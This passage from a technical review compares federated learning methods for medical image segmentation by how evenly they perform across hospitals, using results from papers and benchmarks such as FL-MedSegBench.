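| Liver tumours | UTNet | 0.429 → 0.450 | 0.656 → 0.639 | 0.624 → 0.612 |

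The polyp gains are smaller than the variation between the five cross-validation folds. The liver gains are larger, but each comes from a single run, and scores for larger tumours fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points. FedGS may be a sensible choice if finding small tumours matters most. These results are not direct evidence about fairness between participating hospitals, because the test images came from a centre that took no part in training and the liver "centres" are divisions of one dataset.

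### FedBCS+, a 2026 successor

*Decouple, Purify and Unite* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea of weighting sites by how much their data differ, in a method called FedBCS+. Each site summarises its images in a few average feature vectors, called prototypes, for the inside of the structure, its boundary and the background. The server compares these prototypes with the consensus of all sites and adds more weight in each round to sites whose prototypes are further from that consensus.

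Before calculating the prototypes, FedBCS+ reduces differences in image style, such as contrast. The remaining distance should therefore depend less on the scanner and more on what the images show. Fed-LWR has no such step, so an unusual scanner can raise a site's weight directly.

With five-fold cross-validation, the prostate mean rose from 79.14 under FedAvg to 82.45 under FedBCS+, and the spread fell from 4.62 to 3.52 (dividing by n). The spread also fell from 10.47 to 7.71 on polyps, from 8.39 to 6.56 on breast ultrasound, and from 4.20 to 3.51 on microscope images of cell nuclei. FedBCS+ changes the network, the training loss and the weights together, so these figures do not show what the weights contributed to fairness. On the cell nuclei, adding only the new weights to FedAvg raised the mean by 2.67 points, more than either of the other two changes alone, but Zhao and colleagues give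 no spread for that test. They also did not compare FedBCS+ with FedCE, Fed-LWR or FedEvi.

### When an unusual site is not an under-served one

All the site-weighting methods above, from FedCE to FedBCS+, treat difference as a sign that a site needs more influence. This is reasonable when the site has valid but rare images, as the unusual retinal source probably does. But a site can also look different because its labels are faulty, its images are corrupted or it has very little data.

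In the example with three hospitals, C's numbers could just as well come from a hospital whose staff often outlined the wrong structure. Training on those labels would pull the model in a different direction, and a model built without C would disagree with C's labels, so the product version of FedCE would still give C 85% of the weight. Validation data would not reveal the problem, because C's validation labels have the same errors. Poor labels already do more harm when they are concentrated at some sites, so giving those sites extra weight could make FedCE worse than FedAvg. Jiang and colleagues left this case to future work.

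A small dataset can have a similar effect even when nothing is wrong with it. Suppose that all hospitals have the same kind of images, and each update is the same correct direction plus random noise that shrinks as the number of images n grows. If the noise has a squared length of 100 ÷ n times that of the correct direction, the cosine similarity to that direction is about 1 ÷ √(1 + 100 ÷ n):

| Images at the site | Cosine similarity | Direction term |
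|---|---|---|
| 400 different ones | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 25 different ones | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| One, copied 400 times | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The small hospital's direction term is five times the large hospital's, even though they have the same kind of data, and the free rider's is the highest. FedCE's error term would offset the small hospital's high direction term, because a model trained on the other sites' data would perform well on the small hospital's data.

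FedEvi's reliability score R should lower the weight of a hospital with random label errors, because training on contradictory labels makes a model's predictions more uncertain. It would not detect consistent errors. If one hospital's experts always draw the outline too wide, its local model will have low uncertainty and R will be high. The score is also sensitive to a few easy images, because it averages the reciprocals of each image's aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainties of 0.01 and 0.50 on two images give an R of 51, while 0.10 on both gives only 10, even though the second pair has a lower average.

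*FIVA* (2025), a method for CT scans, averages models by inverse variance, so more uncertain models count for less. This protects against poor data but can also reduce the influence of a hospital with rare patients. *Adaptive Aggregation Weights for Federated Segmentation of Pancreas MRI* (2024) instead gives more weight in later rounds to sites that have improved the model's performance, so a site's influence doesn't depend only on how much its data differ.

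Even which hospital does badly depends on the experiment. Three papers give FedAvg's scores for the six prostate sites by name:

| Hospital or source | Zhu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIDMC | 88.99 | 80.25 | 71.79 |
| BMC | 86.29 | 88.26 | 82.50 |
| HK | 78.48 | 90.69 | 81.74 |
| I2CVB | 87.06 | 83.16 | 82.99 |
| RUNMC | 76.35 | 87.07 | 82.29 |
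| UCL | 87.15 | 85.17 | 73.55 |

BIDMC has the best score in the first column and the worst in the other two. HK is second-worst in the first column and best in the second. Small test sets are one likely reason the rankings differ between columns. Chen and colleagues tested HK on 26 slices, probably from two patients. Differences in image preparation and training may also contribute. A low score in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a hospital's patients are unusual.

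A site's local score, from a model trained only on its own data, helps to separate some of these cases. In Yan and colleagues' prostate data, site 6 scored 85.43 alone and 80.66 under FedAvg, so a better result was possible there. Fed-LWR reached 92.21. A site that scores badly both alone and in the shared model may have hard cases, too little data or random label errors. Consistent label errors can produce a high local score, because the test labels contain them too. Before a server gives such a hospital most of the weight, someone outside the hospital would have to check a sample of its outlines.

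## Methods that adapt the model or the images to each site

Changing the aggregation weights affects which hospitals the shared model suits best, but every hospital still gets the same model. Personalised methods give each site a partly or wholly different model, so improving performance at one hospital need not reduce it at another. Other methods keep a single model and try to reduce the conflict between sites by making their images more alike or by limiting client drift.

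### Ditto

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, give each site k its own model, vₖ, with a penalty for moving away from the shared model w:

minimise over vₖ: Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ ÷ 2) × ‖vₖ − w‖²

Fₖ is the average loss on the site's images, and ‖vₖ − w‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' parameters. The setting λ, which is unrelated to the λ in AFL and EAGLE, controls the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, Ditto is the same as local training. As λ grows, each site's model approaches the shared one. In each round:

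1. The server sends w to the sites.
2. Each site trains a copy of w as in FedAvg and sends it back.
3. The site also trains its own model with steps of the form vₖ ← vₖ − η(∇Fₖ(vₖ) + λ(vₖ − w)). This model stays at the site.
4. The server averages the copies from step 2.

The sites' own models never affect the shared one, which is therefore the model that FedAvg would have produced.

The earlier single-parameter example shows the penalty's effect. Site A's loss is w², site B's is 9(w − 1)², and client drift has left the shared value of w at 0.5.

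| λ | A's own value | B's own value | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (local training) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Very large (shared model) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Local training looks perfect here only because the table shows training losses. A hospital with few images can reach a low training loss by training alone and still segment new patients' images badly. Keeping its model close to the shared one helps prevent this.

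Li, Hu and colleagues work out the best penalty strength λ for a simple problem in which each site estimates one number from n noisy measurements. If the noise has variance σ² and the true numbers vary between sites with variance τ², the best λ is σ² ÷ (nτ²). The penalty should therefore be weaker when sites have more data or differ more from each other. In this problem, the same λ gives both the lowest average error and the smallest spread in error between sites.

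Ditto averaged 83.4% accuracy on handwritten characters from many devices, compared with 80.4% for the shared model and 62.8% for local training. The standard deviation across devices was 9 points for Ditto, 11 for the shared model and 15 for local training. In a separate comparison on the same data, a simpler method, in which each device continued training the finished shared model on its own data, did nearly as well. It reached 81.5% accuracy with a spread of 9 points, compared with 83.6% and 10 points for Ditto.

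In these tests, most devices chose the penalty weight λ from 0.1, 1 and 2 using their own validation data. Zhu and colleagues used 0.001 for every site and task in their benchmark. Such a weak penalty may be why Ditto stayed so close to local training on their pancreas scans, although penalties are not strictly comparable between networks. The penalty or the way they initialized the sites' models must still have had some effect, because Ditto scored 77.83 at the small prostate site HK, while local training scored only 62.32.

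### FedBN and SiloBN

Sites can avoid the harm done by averaging batch normalisation statistics if each keeps its own. Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues (2020), in *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets*, introduced SiloBN, which Zhu and colleagues call SioBN, for this purpose. FedBN keeps more of the layer at the site:

| Method | Mean and variance | Learned scale and offset |
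|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Averaged | Averaged |
| SiloBN | Local | Averaged |
| FedBN | Local | Local |

*FedBN* illustrates the idea with two sites that fit the curve y = cos(wx) to inputs with different variances. Averaging w worked well when each site kept its own scaling, but averaging the scaling too gave a large error. The example supports keeping the statistics local, as both methods do, because the scaling is the standard deviation of each site's inputs. It is not evidence for also keeping the learned scale and offset local.

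Andreux and colleagues tested SiloBN on classifying small patches of lymph node slides as tumour or healthy. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. The federated results below come from runs with ten training steps between averaging rounds.

| Training | Normalisation layers | Two hospitals | Five hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 |
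| Local | Yes | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| FedAvg | Yes | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| SiloBN | Yes | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| FedAvg | No | 0.92 | 0.89 |

SiloBN matched pooled training, but FedAvg roughly matched it too after the researchers removed the normalisation layers. Much of SiloBN's advantage in this test therefore came from avoiding a problem with averaging those layers, and less came from fitting each hospital better.

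Local statistics can also be unreliable if a site has few images. In the brain tumour tests of Naseer and colleagues, the average worst-site score over five seeds was 0.497 ± 0.033 for FedBN and 0.502 ± 0.018 for FedAvg (95% confidence intervals). Naseer and colleagues suspect that 200 slices per site per round were too few to estimate the statistics well, but they did not test this by retraining FedBN on the full data.

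### FedPer and FedRoD

*Personalized Federated Learning with Exact Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Nikoloutsopoulos, Koutsopoulos and Titsias, 2022) describes FedPer, which keeps the last few layers of the network at each site and averages the rest. Each site trains both parts together but sends only the shared layers to the server. In segmentation, the last layers turn the network's features into a label for each pixel, so local versions could adapt to a hospital whose experts draw wider outlines.

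Local output layers cannot do much if the shared layers fail to pick up the structure in the first place. The polyp dataset ETIS-Larib may be such a case, and two experiments agree on it:

| Experiment | FedAvg | FedPer | FedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiranthika and Saeedi | 44.3 | 48.1 | 65.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 49.7 | 49.5 | 60.2 |

Local normalisation layers, which run through the whole network, helped far more than local output layers in both.

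FedRoD has two output parts, a general predictor that all sites share and a small module that each site trains on top of it to reduce its own error. It was designed to give good shared and local results at once, but it was unstable in Zhu and colleagues' segmentation tests, where its score at HK was 62.38 ± 26.17 over three runs.

### Why separate parameters can lower the spread

None of these methods needs to change the aggregation weights to help a neglected site. Ditto shows why most clearly. A site could always choose the shared model as its own, in which case the penalty would be zero. If local training finds the best vₖ, then

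Fₖ(vₖ) ≤ Fₖ(w) − (λ ÷ 2) × ‖vₖ − w‖²

So no site's training loss is higher than it would be with the shared model. A site that the shared model already fits well has little to gain, while one it fits poorly may gain a lot, as site B did in the example. When that happens, the losses become more even without any of them rising.

The guarantee does not cover new patients, and Ditto's test scores were lower than FedAvg's at five of the six hospitals in Zhu and colleagues' prostate study. Personalisation can also do little for a hospital whose scans are hard for any model to segment.

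### What a new hospital would receive

A hospital that joins after training has no local parameters, so it may not get the model behind the published scores.

| Method | What a new hospital would receive | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Ditto | The complete shared model | Nothing, but it would need outlined images to train its own version |
| SiloBN | Everything except the means and variances | Some of its own images, without outlines |
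| FedBN | Everything except the normalisation layers | Images, plus a scale and offset borrowed from another site or trained on outlines |
| FedPer | A network without its last layers | Outlined images, or another site's last layers |
| FedRoD | The shared predictor | Nothing, but it would need outlined images to train its own module |

A new hospital would get none of Ditto's improvement in fairness, because Ditto's shared model is the same as FedAvg's. With SiloBN, the hospital would run a batch of its images through the network to calculate the missing normalisation statistics. Andreux and colleagues did this when they trained a model on data from two hospitals and tested it on data from five. SiloBN's average score was higher than the 0.92 for FedAvg without normalisation layers, and SiloBN's results varied less between hospitals.

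A new site can also combine the participants' models. The survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) describes how a related method, LG-FedAvg, runs all the trained local models on a new device's data and averages their outputs. Hospitals would have to share the local parts of their models to do this. Zhu and colleagues tested seven methods on datasets from outside the federation, but none of the methods was personalised.

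### FedRDN, FedProx and FedNova

FedRDN trains one shared model, but during training each site rescales its images using statistics picked at random from across the federation, such as another hospital's average brightness and contrast. The model then learns from the same anatomy in several styles. The hospitals share only these statistics about their images.

On Zhu and colleagues' polyp data, FedRDN raised the score at ETIS-Larib from 49.68 to 65.85 and reduced the spread from 14.23 to 8.95. On their prostate data, the spread rose from 4.80 to 6.15, mainly because the score at RUNMC fell from 76.35 to 71.92. The gain at ETIS-Larib is more than five times its standard error, but the drop at RUNMC is smaller than its standard error.

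FedProx uses the same penalty as Ditto, but applies it to the copy that a site sends back. Each site minimises Fₖ(wₖ) + (λ ÷ 2) × ‖wₖ − w‖², which limits how far its copy can drift in one round. In the one-parameter example, the best shared value is 0.9. The shared value settles at 0.5 under FedAvg, 0.64 under FedProx with λ = 2, and 0.83 with λ = 18. B's loss is 2.25 under FedAvg, 1.15 with λ = 2, and 0.25 with λ = 18. A strong penalty helps B in FedProx, whereas in Ditto it keeps B's model close to a bad shared model. A stronger penalty also slows training, since each round covers 70% of the remaining distance to the final shared value with λ = 2 but only 30% with λ = 18.

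Naseer and colleagues found that FedProx made performance less even across sites, the opposite of its intended effect. Over five seeds, its worst-site score averaged 0.487, compared with 0.502 for FedAvg (p = 0.019), and the gap between the best and worst sites was 0.103, compared with 0.087. They suggest, but did not test, that the shared model already favoured the site with unaltered images, so keeping local models close to the shared model stopped the hardest site from adapting. Slower training could also explain the result, since FedProx lowered the best site's score too, from 0.676 to 0.654, in their single run on the full data. However, they report that all methods had levelled off by round eight or nine of ten.

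FedProx did much better in the retinal experiments of Siomos and colleagues. The score at the weakest site under FedAvg rose from 74.53 to 84.24, and the spread across sites fell from 7.79 to 4.91.

FedNova adjusts each site's update for the number of training steps behind it. This should make a site's influence proportional to its number of images, rather than roughly to the square of that number as under FedAvg. On the polyp data, this would raise ETIS-Larib's share from about 6% to 14% and lower that of the largest dataset, CVC-ClinicDB, from 62% to 42%. ETIS-Larib's score also rose, from 49.68 to 58.79, and CVC-ClinicDB's fell from 85.14 to 80.57. On the pathology data, where all three sites have 60 images, Zhu and colleagues' results for FedNova and FedAvg are identical, as expected.

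### FedCLAM's momentum and dampening

Momentum means that each update to the shared model also includes part of the previous updates, which smooths out changes of direction between rounds. FedCLAM sets the amount of momentum from the progress of training at each site. Let Lₖ⁰ and Lₖ be site k's validation loss before and after local training in a round, and Tₖ its training loss. Then

momentum: βₖ = sigmoid(c × (Lₖ⁰ − Lₖ) ÷ Lₖ)

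dampening: τₖ = 1 − (Tₖ ÷ Lₖ)^α

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. Siomos and colleagues set c and α to 1. Momentum is high when local training has greatly reduced the validation loss. Dampening is high when the training loss is far below the validation loss, a sign that the model has overfitted to the site's training images.

The server keeps a running update uₖ for each site and combines these updates with equal weights:

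uₖ ← βₖ × uₖ + (1 − τₖ) × Δ

w ← w − s × (average of all uₖ)

Here Δ is the average of w − wₖ over the sites, and s is the server's step size.

Suppose local training lowers the validation loss from 0.30 to 0.20 at hospital A, where the final training loss is 0.18, and from 0.42 to 0.40 at hospital B, where the final training loss is 0.20.

| | Momentum β | Dampening τ | New running update |
|---|---|---|---|
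| A | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.62 × old + 0.90 × Δ |
| B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 × old + 0.50 × Δ |

Siomos and colleagues say that sites with greater validation improvements have more influence on the shared model. Their published formula does not quite do this, because it uses the same average, Δ, for every site. Site A's good progress makes the server take a larger step, but not in A's own direction. If the server used each site's own change in place of Δ, A's new update would count for 64% and site B's for 36%. q-FedAvg would tend to give B more weight, because B's loss is higher.

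FedCLAM favours sites that improve during local training, which need not harm a hospital where the shared model performs badly. If that hospital's images are easy to learn from, local training will sharply reduce its validation loss and its momentum will be high. A hospital with inherently difficult scans would have a high loss that hardly falls. FedCLAM could therefore distinguish between these two kinds of site, which weighting by loss treats alike, though Siomos and colleagues did not test this.

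### FedCLAM's intensity-matching loss

FedCLAM also adds a term to the training loss that compares the brightness of the pixels inside the predicted and reference outlines. For each image, the calculation sets every pixel outside the reference outline to zero and sorts the resulting values, X₁ to Xₙ. It then multiplies the original pixels by the model's predicted probabilities and sorts those values, Y₁ to Yₙ. The added loss is

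√(Σ(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² ÷ n)

and the total loss is the usual segmentation loss plus 0.01 times this amount.

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The expert marks the first two, which gives 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0. If the model marks the first and third with certainty, its sorted values are 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0. The two lists differ only in the second value, by 0.5, so the added loss is √(0.25 ÷ 4) = 0.25. Sorting discards the pixels' positions, so marking a wrong pixel of the right brightness would add nothing to this loss, and the usual loss is still needed to place the outline correctly. Siomos and colleagues intend the extra term to make the model less dependent on each scanner's brightness and contrast.

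### FedCLAM's retinal results

| Method | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Mean | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.53 | 90.83 | 90.80 | 82.71 | 84.72 | 7.79 |
| FedAvgM, the same momentum for all sites | 81.58 | 90.52 | 90.55 | 80.81 | 85.86 | 5.40 |
| FedDyn, a correction for client drift | 85.78 | 90.28 | 90.87 | 83.05 | 87.49 | 3.73 |
| FedCLAM | 88.14 | 90.30 | 91.66 | 85.17 | 88.82 | 2.83 |

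FedCLAM reduced the spread in scores across sites from 7.79 to 2.83. The two weakest sites gained 13.61 and 2.46 points, and only site 2's score fell, by 0.53 points. On prostate images, where FedAvg's scores were already similar across sites, the spread rose slightly.

The comparison with FedAvg probably makes FedCLAM look more distinctive than it is. All eight other methods in the experiment scored at least 79.56 at site 1, so almost any change to FedAvg helped there. FedCLAM's spread is 0.9 points smaller than FedDyn's, a difference measured on four sites with no repeated runs reported.

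Siomos and colleagues also tested the two parts of FedCLAM separately. Intensity matching alone raised the retinal mean from 84.72 to 86.93, and momentum with dampening alone raised it to 88.27. They give no spread for either version, so it is unclear which part made the scores more even.

### Adapting the images or the model

In *When to Adapt?*, Shiranthika and Saeedi compared adapting the model with adapting the images. They used six tasks, three in segmentation and three in classification, each with four datasets as sites. Within each task, all methods used the same network and number of training rounds. The methods that adapt images range from matching brightness histograms to neural networks that redraw one site's images in another's style.

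They conclude that adapting the model works better when sites differ in structure, such as the shape of polyps, and adapting the images works better when sites differ mainly in appearance, as in chest X-rays for tuberculosis. When sites differ only slightly, they find that the two approaches perform similarly.

The site scores support this rule only weakly. The table gives means over the four sites, calculated from the published scores. The last column includes only methods that produce a separate model for each site. The tuberculosis scores are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

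| Task | Local training | FedAvg | Best method adapting images | Best personalised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.80 (MixStyle) | 0.81 (local fine-tuning) |
| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 (CoMoGAN) | 0.94 (local fine-tuning) |
| Breast tumours | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 (CoMoGAN) | 0.90 (Ditto) |
| Tuberculosis | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.78 (AdaIN) | 0.84 (Ditto) |

The polyp row leaves out Ditto because its perfect scores are implausible. Without Ditto, personalised methods score about 0.01 higher than MixStyle, which mixes image statistics between styles. The next-best polyp method in the original table, FedAdam, scored 0.88. Shiranthika and Saeedi count FedAdam as personalisation, but it changes how the server updates a single shared model.

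Ditto, a personalised method, had the highest mean score of any federated method on tuberculosis, although the task was expected to favour methods that adapt the images. Most other personalised methods did badly, and FedBN scored zero at all four sites, which suggests that its training failed. The best image-adapting methods greatly improved results at the weakest sites. At the two sites where FedAvg had a kappa of zero, AdaIN, which transfers image style, reached 0.55 and 0.84.

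Local training had a higher mean than every method in the table on the two tasks where sites differed most. A hospital in such a federation should therefore check whether it needs the shared model before choosing how to adapt it. The test sets are small, with 19 images at ETIS-Larib and 13 at one tuberculosis site, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Shiranthika and Saeedi note that hospitals would not normally know in advance how their data differ.

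### FedSCA and a large pretrained model

*FedSCA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from Medical-SAM, a large segmentation model with small trainable layers, called adapters, inserted between its existing layers. Each site trains only the adapters, which have 56 million parameters, compared with 357 million for the full model. The site sends the server only the adapter nearest the model's input and keeps the rest. This reduces the data sent to about a thirty-fifth of what sharing all the adapters would require.

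The server then mixes the shared adapters differently for each site. It gives more weight to adapters from larger sites and to adapters whose parameters are similar to the receiving site's. An unusual hospital can therefore learn mostly from hospitals like it, whereas FedCE would give it more influence over everyone's model.

The table compares FedSCA with FedFMS, which averages all the adapters. The means and spreads are calculated from the published site scores, with each site weighted equally and a divisor of n.

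| Task | Mean, FedFMS → FedSCA | Worst-site score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, 6 sites | 88.2 → 91.2 | 84.6 → 89.1 | 2.2 → 1.2 |
| Polyps, 4 sites | 79.0 → 85.1 | 62.6 → 76.1 | 10.9 → 6.2 |
| Retina, 4 sites | 86.7 → 90.4 | 78.2 → 86.4 | 5.1 → 2.3 |

Every site improved on all three tasks. The published polyp averages, 82.9 and 87.2, are higher than those in the table because they weight each site by its number of images. This weighting partly hides the low scores at the two weakest sites.

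Both parts of the method seem to matter. Zhang, Gao and colleagues report the intersection over union on polyps for each part separately and for both together. At site 3, the weakest site, sharing only the lowest adapter raised the score from 55.5 to 66.3, the similarity-based mixture alone raised it to 65.8, and using both raised it to 69.2. At site 2, only the mixture helped on its own.

Collaboration may explain little of these gains. Most of each site's trained parameters stay local, and on prostate images the results got worse when sites shared more than about four of the 36 adapters. Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not report results with no shared adapters, so a hospital that fine-tuned Medical-SAM only on its own scans might have done just as well.

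## What broad benchmarks and hospital deployments found

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a new method, and their authors had little reason to tune the older methods well. Benchmarks run many existing methods under the same conditions. Deployments, where training runs on each institution's own computers, are much rarer, and only a few have published a score for each site.

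### FeTS, FLamby and the first benchmarks

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative, led by the University of Pennsylvania, was one of the first large deployments. *OpenFL* (2022) reports that it included 71 clinical sites worldwide. The sites retrained a public model that outlines glioblastoma, a malignant brain tumour. Their validation Dice rose by about 25%, according to *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* (2026). That overall figure does not show whether the weakest hospitals benefited.

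The FeTS challenge and the 2024 brain tumour benchmark by Manthe and colleagues both report results for each institution. Naseer and colleagues consider these the closest to their own work. They note that both treat the worst site's score as a secondary result and neither repeats the evaluation with different random seeds.

FLamby (2022) is a collection of healthcare datasets for federated learning, including three for 3D segmentation. Zhu and colleagues point out that FLamby did not test personalised methods.

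### FL-MedSegBench

Zhu and colleagues built FL-MedSegBench from 27 datasets covering nine tasks and ten types of image. They compared eight methods that train one shared model and five personalised methods. Within each task, all methods used the same type of network and trained for 100 rounds, and the results are averages over three runs. They give fairness figures for every task except outlining the eyelid's oil glands, which has only two sites.

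Each cell below gives the mean, the spread and the worst-site score, in that order.

| Method | Prostate | Polyps | Pancreas | Retinal vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.05 / 4.80 / 76.35 | 74.36 / 14.23 / 49.68 | 60.98 / 15.10 / 33.97 | 73.01 / 3.28 / 68.50 |
| FedRDN | 83.42 / 6.15 / 71.92 | 78.85 / 8.95 / 65.85 | 63.23 / 16.13 / 32.99 | 73.05 / 3.68 / 67.81 |
| FedNova | 84.05 / 5.46 / 74.94 | 75.92 / 10.60 / 58.79 | 62.55 / 12.73 / 41.83 | 73.98 / 3.68 / 68.86 |
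| FedBN | 83.55 / 6.31 / 73.86 | 78.30 / 9.75 / 60.19 | 60.98 / 15.89 / 34.36 | 75.71 / 3.84 / 69.62 |
| Ditto | 82.21 / 2.93 / 77.83 | 75.42 / 5.62 / 68.07 | 45.92 / 24.77 / 14.60 | 65.75 / 5.33 / 55.79 |

The ranking depends heavily on the task. Ditto has the lowest spread and the highest worst-site score of all 13 methods on prostate and polyps, but the highest spread on the pancreas. Across the eight tasks, six different methods have the lowest spread at least once, and seven have the highest worst-site score. Chance explains some of this. On brain tumours, 11 of the 13 spreads lie between 3.98 and 4.53, so their order means little.

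The next table shows how many of the eight tasks each method did better on than FedAvg. It also includes FedAWA, which adjusts the aggregation weights according to the direction of each site's update.

| Method | Higher mean | Lower spread | Higher worst-site score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNova | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| FedAWA | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| FedBN | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| FedRDN | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Ditto | 2 | 5 | 3 |

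Zhu and colleagues call FedRDN the most balanced of the shared-model methods, but their results support this on only two of the eight tasks. FedRDN raised the worst-site score by 16 points on polyps and 7 on pathology slides, and lowered it on the other six tasks. Its spread across sites was higher than FedAvg's on every task except polyps. Their praise for FedNova is better supported, because its mean was never lower than FedAvg's and its worst-site score fell on only two tasks, by 1.41 points on the prostate and 0.29 on brain tumours.

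### Ditto at the weakest sites

Zhu and colleagues recommend personalised methods like Ditto when the main concern is protecting the weakest sites. The table shows whether this advice holds on all eight tasks. It also includes local training, with spreads calculated from the published site scores.

| Task | Worst site: local | FedAvg | Ditto | Spread: local | FedAvg | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
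| Prostate | 62.32 | 76.35 | 77.83 | 8.43 | 4.80 | 2.93 |
| Polyps | 65.41 | 49.68 | 68.07 | 7.86 | 14.23 | 5.62 |
| Pathology slides | 68.21 | 60.14 | 64.64 | 2.45 | 4.84 | 3.26 |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.58 | 71.90 | 71.64 | 6.48 | 7.98 | 6.63 |
| Heart MRI | 72.00 | 79.00 | 74.75 | 4.12 | 3.54 | 3.01 |
| Brain tumours | 76.55 | 78.40 | 75.95 | 4.94 | 4.07 | 5.09 |
| Retinal vessels | 70.43 | 68.50 | 55.79 | 3.13 | 3.28 | 5.33 |
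| Pancreas | 16.23 | 33.97 | 14.60 | 23.44 | 15.10 | 24.77 |

Ditto raised the worst-site score on the first three tasks and lowered it on the other five, although the drop on ultrasound was too small to matter. Among the 13 methods, its worst-site score ranked first on two tasks, fifth on one, and tenth or twelfth on the other five. A hospital network that adopted Ditto without testing it first could easily get worse results at its weakest site.

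The heart results, from four hospitals in Spain and one in Hamburg, are a clear case of levelling down. Ditto reduced the spread from 3.54 to 3.01, mostly because the score for Hamburg, the best site under FedAvg, fell from 87.85 to 79.42. Three of the Spanish hospitals, including the weakest, also lost between 3 and 4.3 points, and the fourth gained less than one.

Ditto's training probably went wrong on retinal vessels. The smallest dataset, LES-AV, had the highest score under FedAvg (78.13) and the lowest under Ditto (55.79, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points between runs). Local training scored 78.41 on LES-AV. Zhu and colleagues used a weak penalty, which should make Ditto behave much like local training, so a difference of more than 22 points is hard to explain by the method's design alone.

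Local training does surprisingly well. On retinal vessels and pathology slides, it has a lower spread and a higher worst-site score than any of the 13 federated methods, though its lead in worst-site score is less than half a point on both. It also beats FedAvg on both measures for polyps and ultrasound, but does worse on both for the other four tasks. On the eyelid's oil glands, local training scored higher than every federated method at both sites.

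### Does evenness cost average performance?

Zhu and colleagues see a trade-off between the weakest sites and the average. Their example is the prostate, where Ditto has the best worst-site score but a mean 1.84 points below FedAvg's. Their tables allow a broader check. Comparing each of the other 12 methods with FedAvg on eight tasks gives 96 comparisons:

| | Lower spread than FedAvg | Higher spread than FedAvg |
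|---|---|---|
| Higher mean than FedAvg | 26 | 23 |
| Lower mean than FedAvg | 10 | 33 |

(In the other four, the mean or the spread was the same to within rounding.)

When a method reduced the spread, the mean usually rose too. The spread and the mean both fell in only ten comparisons. These counts are rough, because a difference of 0.05 points counts the same as one of 5 points, and all 12 comparisons on a task share the same FedAvg result.

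Mean score and evenness across sites tend to improve together when FedAvg fails badly at one site, because raising that site's score improves both. Eight of the 26 joint improvements are on polyps, where FedAvg did badly on the ETIS-Larib dataset. FedRDN improved scores at all five polyp sites, raising the mean by 4.49 points and cutting the spread by 5.28. On breast ultrasound, FedAWA had the best mean, spread and worst-site score of all 13 methods. It gained 5.21 points at the weakest site and lost at most one point at any other.

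When no site is far behind, a better model often has a higher spread across sites. On retinal vessels, eight of the 12 methods raised both the mean and the spread. One of them, FedBN, improved all six sites. On pathology slides, FedRDN raised the scores at the three sites by 9.14, 7.46 and 8.22 points, but the spread still rose from 4.84 to 5.32. The higher spread with FedBN and FedRDN is not a meaningful trade-off, because every site improved.

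In the pancreas results, by contrast, PN, which learns one set of normalisation statistics for all sites, scored between 24 and 35 points below FedAvg at every hospital. But its spread was slightly lower, at 14.56 compared with FedAvg's 15.10, so it is the fairer method by the usual definition.

### Sites outside the federation

Zhu and colleagues also tested seven of the shared-model methods on five datasets not used in training. They conclude that a method that works well across the participating sites will probably also work well elsewhere. Their main evidence is FedLWS, which shrinks each layer of the averaged model by a different factor. It did well on the participating vessel and prostate sites and scored best on unseen vessel and prostate images.

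The polyp results fit this conclusion less well. FedLWS scored 20.69 on an unseen polyp dataset, compared with 72.11 for FedAvg. At the participating sites, its mean was only 0.78 points below FedAvg's and its worst-site score only 0.30 points below, so a new hospital could not have predicted from either figure that the model would fail on its data.

### Missing comparisons

The benchmark does not include q-FedAvg, minimax training, FedCE or Fed-LWR. FedAWA and FedNova also change how much each site counts, but they were not designed to make performance more even across sites. As a result, the methods that reweight sites for that purpose have been compared with each other mainly in papers that propose one of them.

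Naseer and colleagues are an exception because they had no method of their own to promote when they tested q-FedAvg. They found no clear benefit. They ranked four federated methods twice, once from a single run on the full data and once from five runs on smaller samples. The ranking by worst-site score was the same both times, but the ranking by best–worst gap changed. This is one reason they prefer the worst-site score as the main measure, though the evidence is weak because it comes from one dataset and four methods.

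A fairer test of the reweighting methods would run them on the eight tasks, with the same networks and several runs each. It would also need to include local training for comparison, because on half of the tasks local training already performed more evenly across sites than FedAvg.

### Deployments that publish site scores

In most studies, researchers simulate the hospitals. Real deployments make up only 5.2% of published studies of federated learning in healthcare, according to a figure cited by Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026) in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*. Some of these deployments are large. *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* (2025) describes one that links 12 hospitals in eight countries to outline lung tumours.

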